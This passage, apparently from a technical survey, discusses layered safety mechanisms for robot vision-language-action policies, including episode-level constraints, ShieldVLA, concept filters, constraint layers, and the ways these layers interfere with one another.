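The safety constraint covers a whole episode, so the policy can learn to take a wider path long before it reaches an obstacle. SAFE-Dict reacts only to the current hidden state. But a constraint on the average still allows rare, serious lapses. For example, a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode on average permits ten collisions in one episode out of every hundred.

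*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses this weakness by training a second network to estimate from images whether the robot is still in a safe region. Training rewards task progress inside that region and recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the method cut the cumulative penalty for unsafe behaviour by 57% on average, and its task success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Safety training, like any fine-tuning, can move the concept directions, so a builder who wants both safety training and a concept dictionary should finish the training before building the dictionary.

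### Dividing the work

Since the safeguards respond to different dangers at different speeds, a robot could use several of them:

| Layer | When it acts | What it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Before use | Common mistakes, such as pushing or tilting objects |
| Concept filter | Each time the policy runs | Known dangerous objects and materials |
| External checker | About once a second | Labels, relations between objects, lack of progress |
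| Constraint layer | Every control step | Collisions and excessive speed near obstacles |
| Motor controller and fallback movement | Up to 1,000 times a second | Excessive force, and reaching a safe position |

The survey recommends a simpler version with two loops. A slow loop, running about once per second, interprets the scene and sets limits, and a fast loop, running about 100 times per second, enforces them. For example, a language model can translate "stay away from the laptop" into a minimum distance that the fast loop then maintains. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides failure detection similarly, with checks for erratic movement running more often than checks for lack of progress, because a stuck robot rarely needs an immediate response.

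In this arrangement, a concept filter could recognise gasoline before the robot's next movement. The slow checker may recognise it too late, and the constraint layer can't recognise it at all. The filter's alarm could also trigger the constraint layer to enforce a larger distance from the stove. That may be more predictable than weakening the concept inside the policy, because the builder would know which movements the limit rules out.

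Researchers have tested some combinations. AEGIS joins a slow vision-language model to a fast constraint layer. According to the survey, Safe-Night VLA combines safety-oriented training on thermal images with a constraint layer at run time. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* describes its layer as compatible with safety-trained policies. But nobody appears to have tested a concept filter with any of these safeguards, or all the layers in one robot.

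The layers could also interfere with each other. Hu and colleagues found that their corrections sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. On the long tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it collided less often. The policy's hidden states may also be unusual in such positions, so a concept filter with a threshold set on undisturbed episodes could raise false alarms there or miss real dangers.
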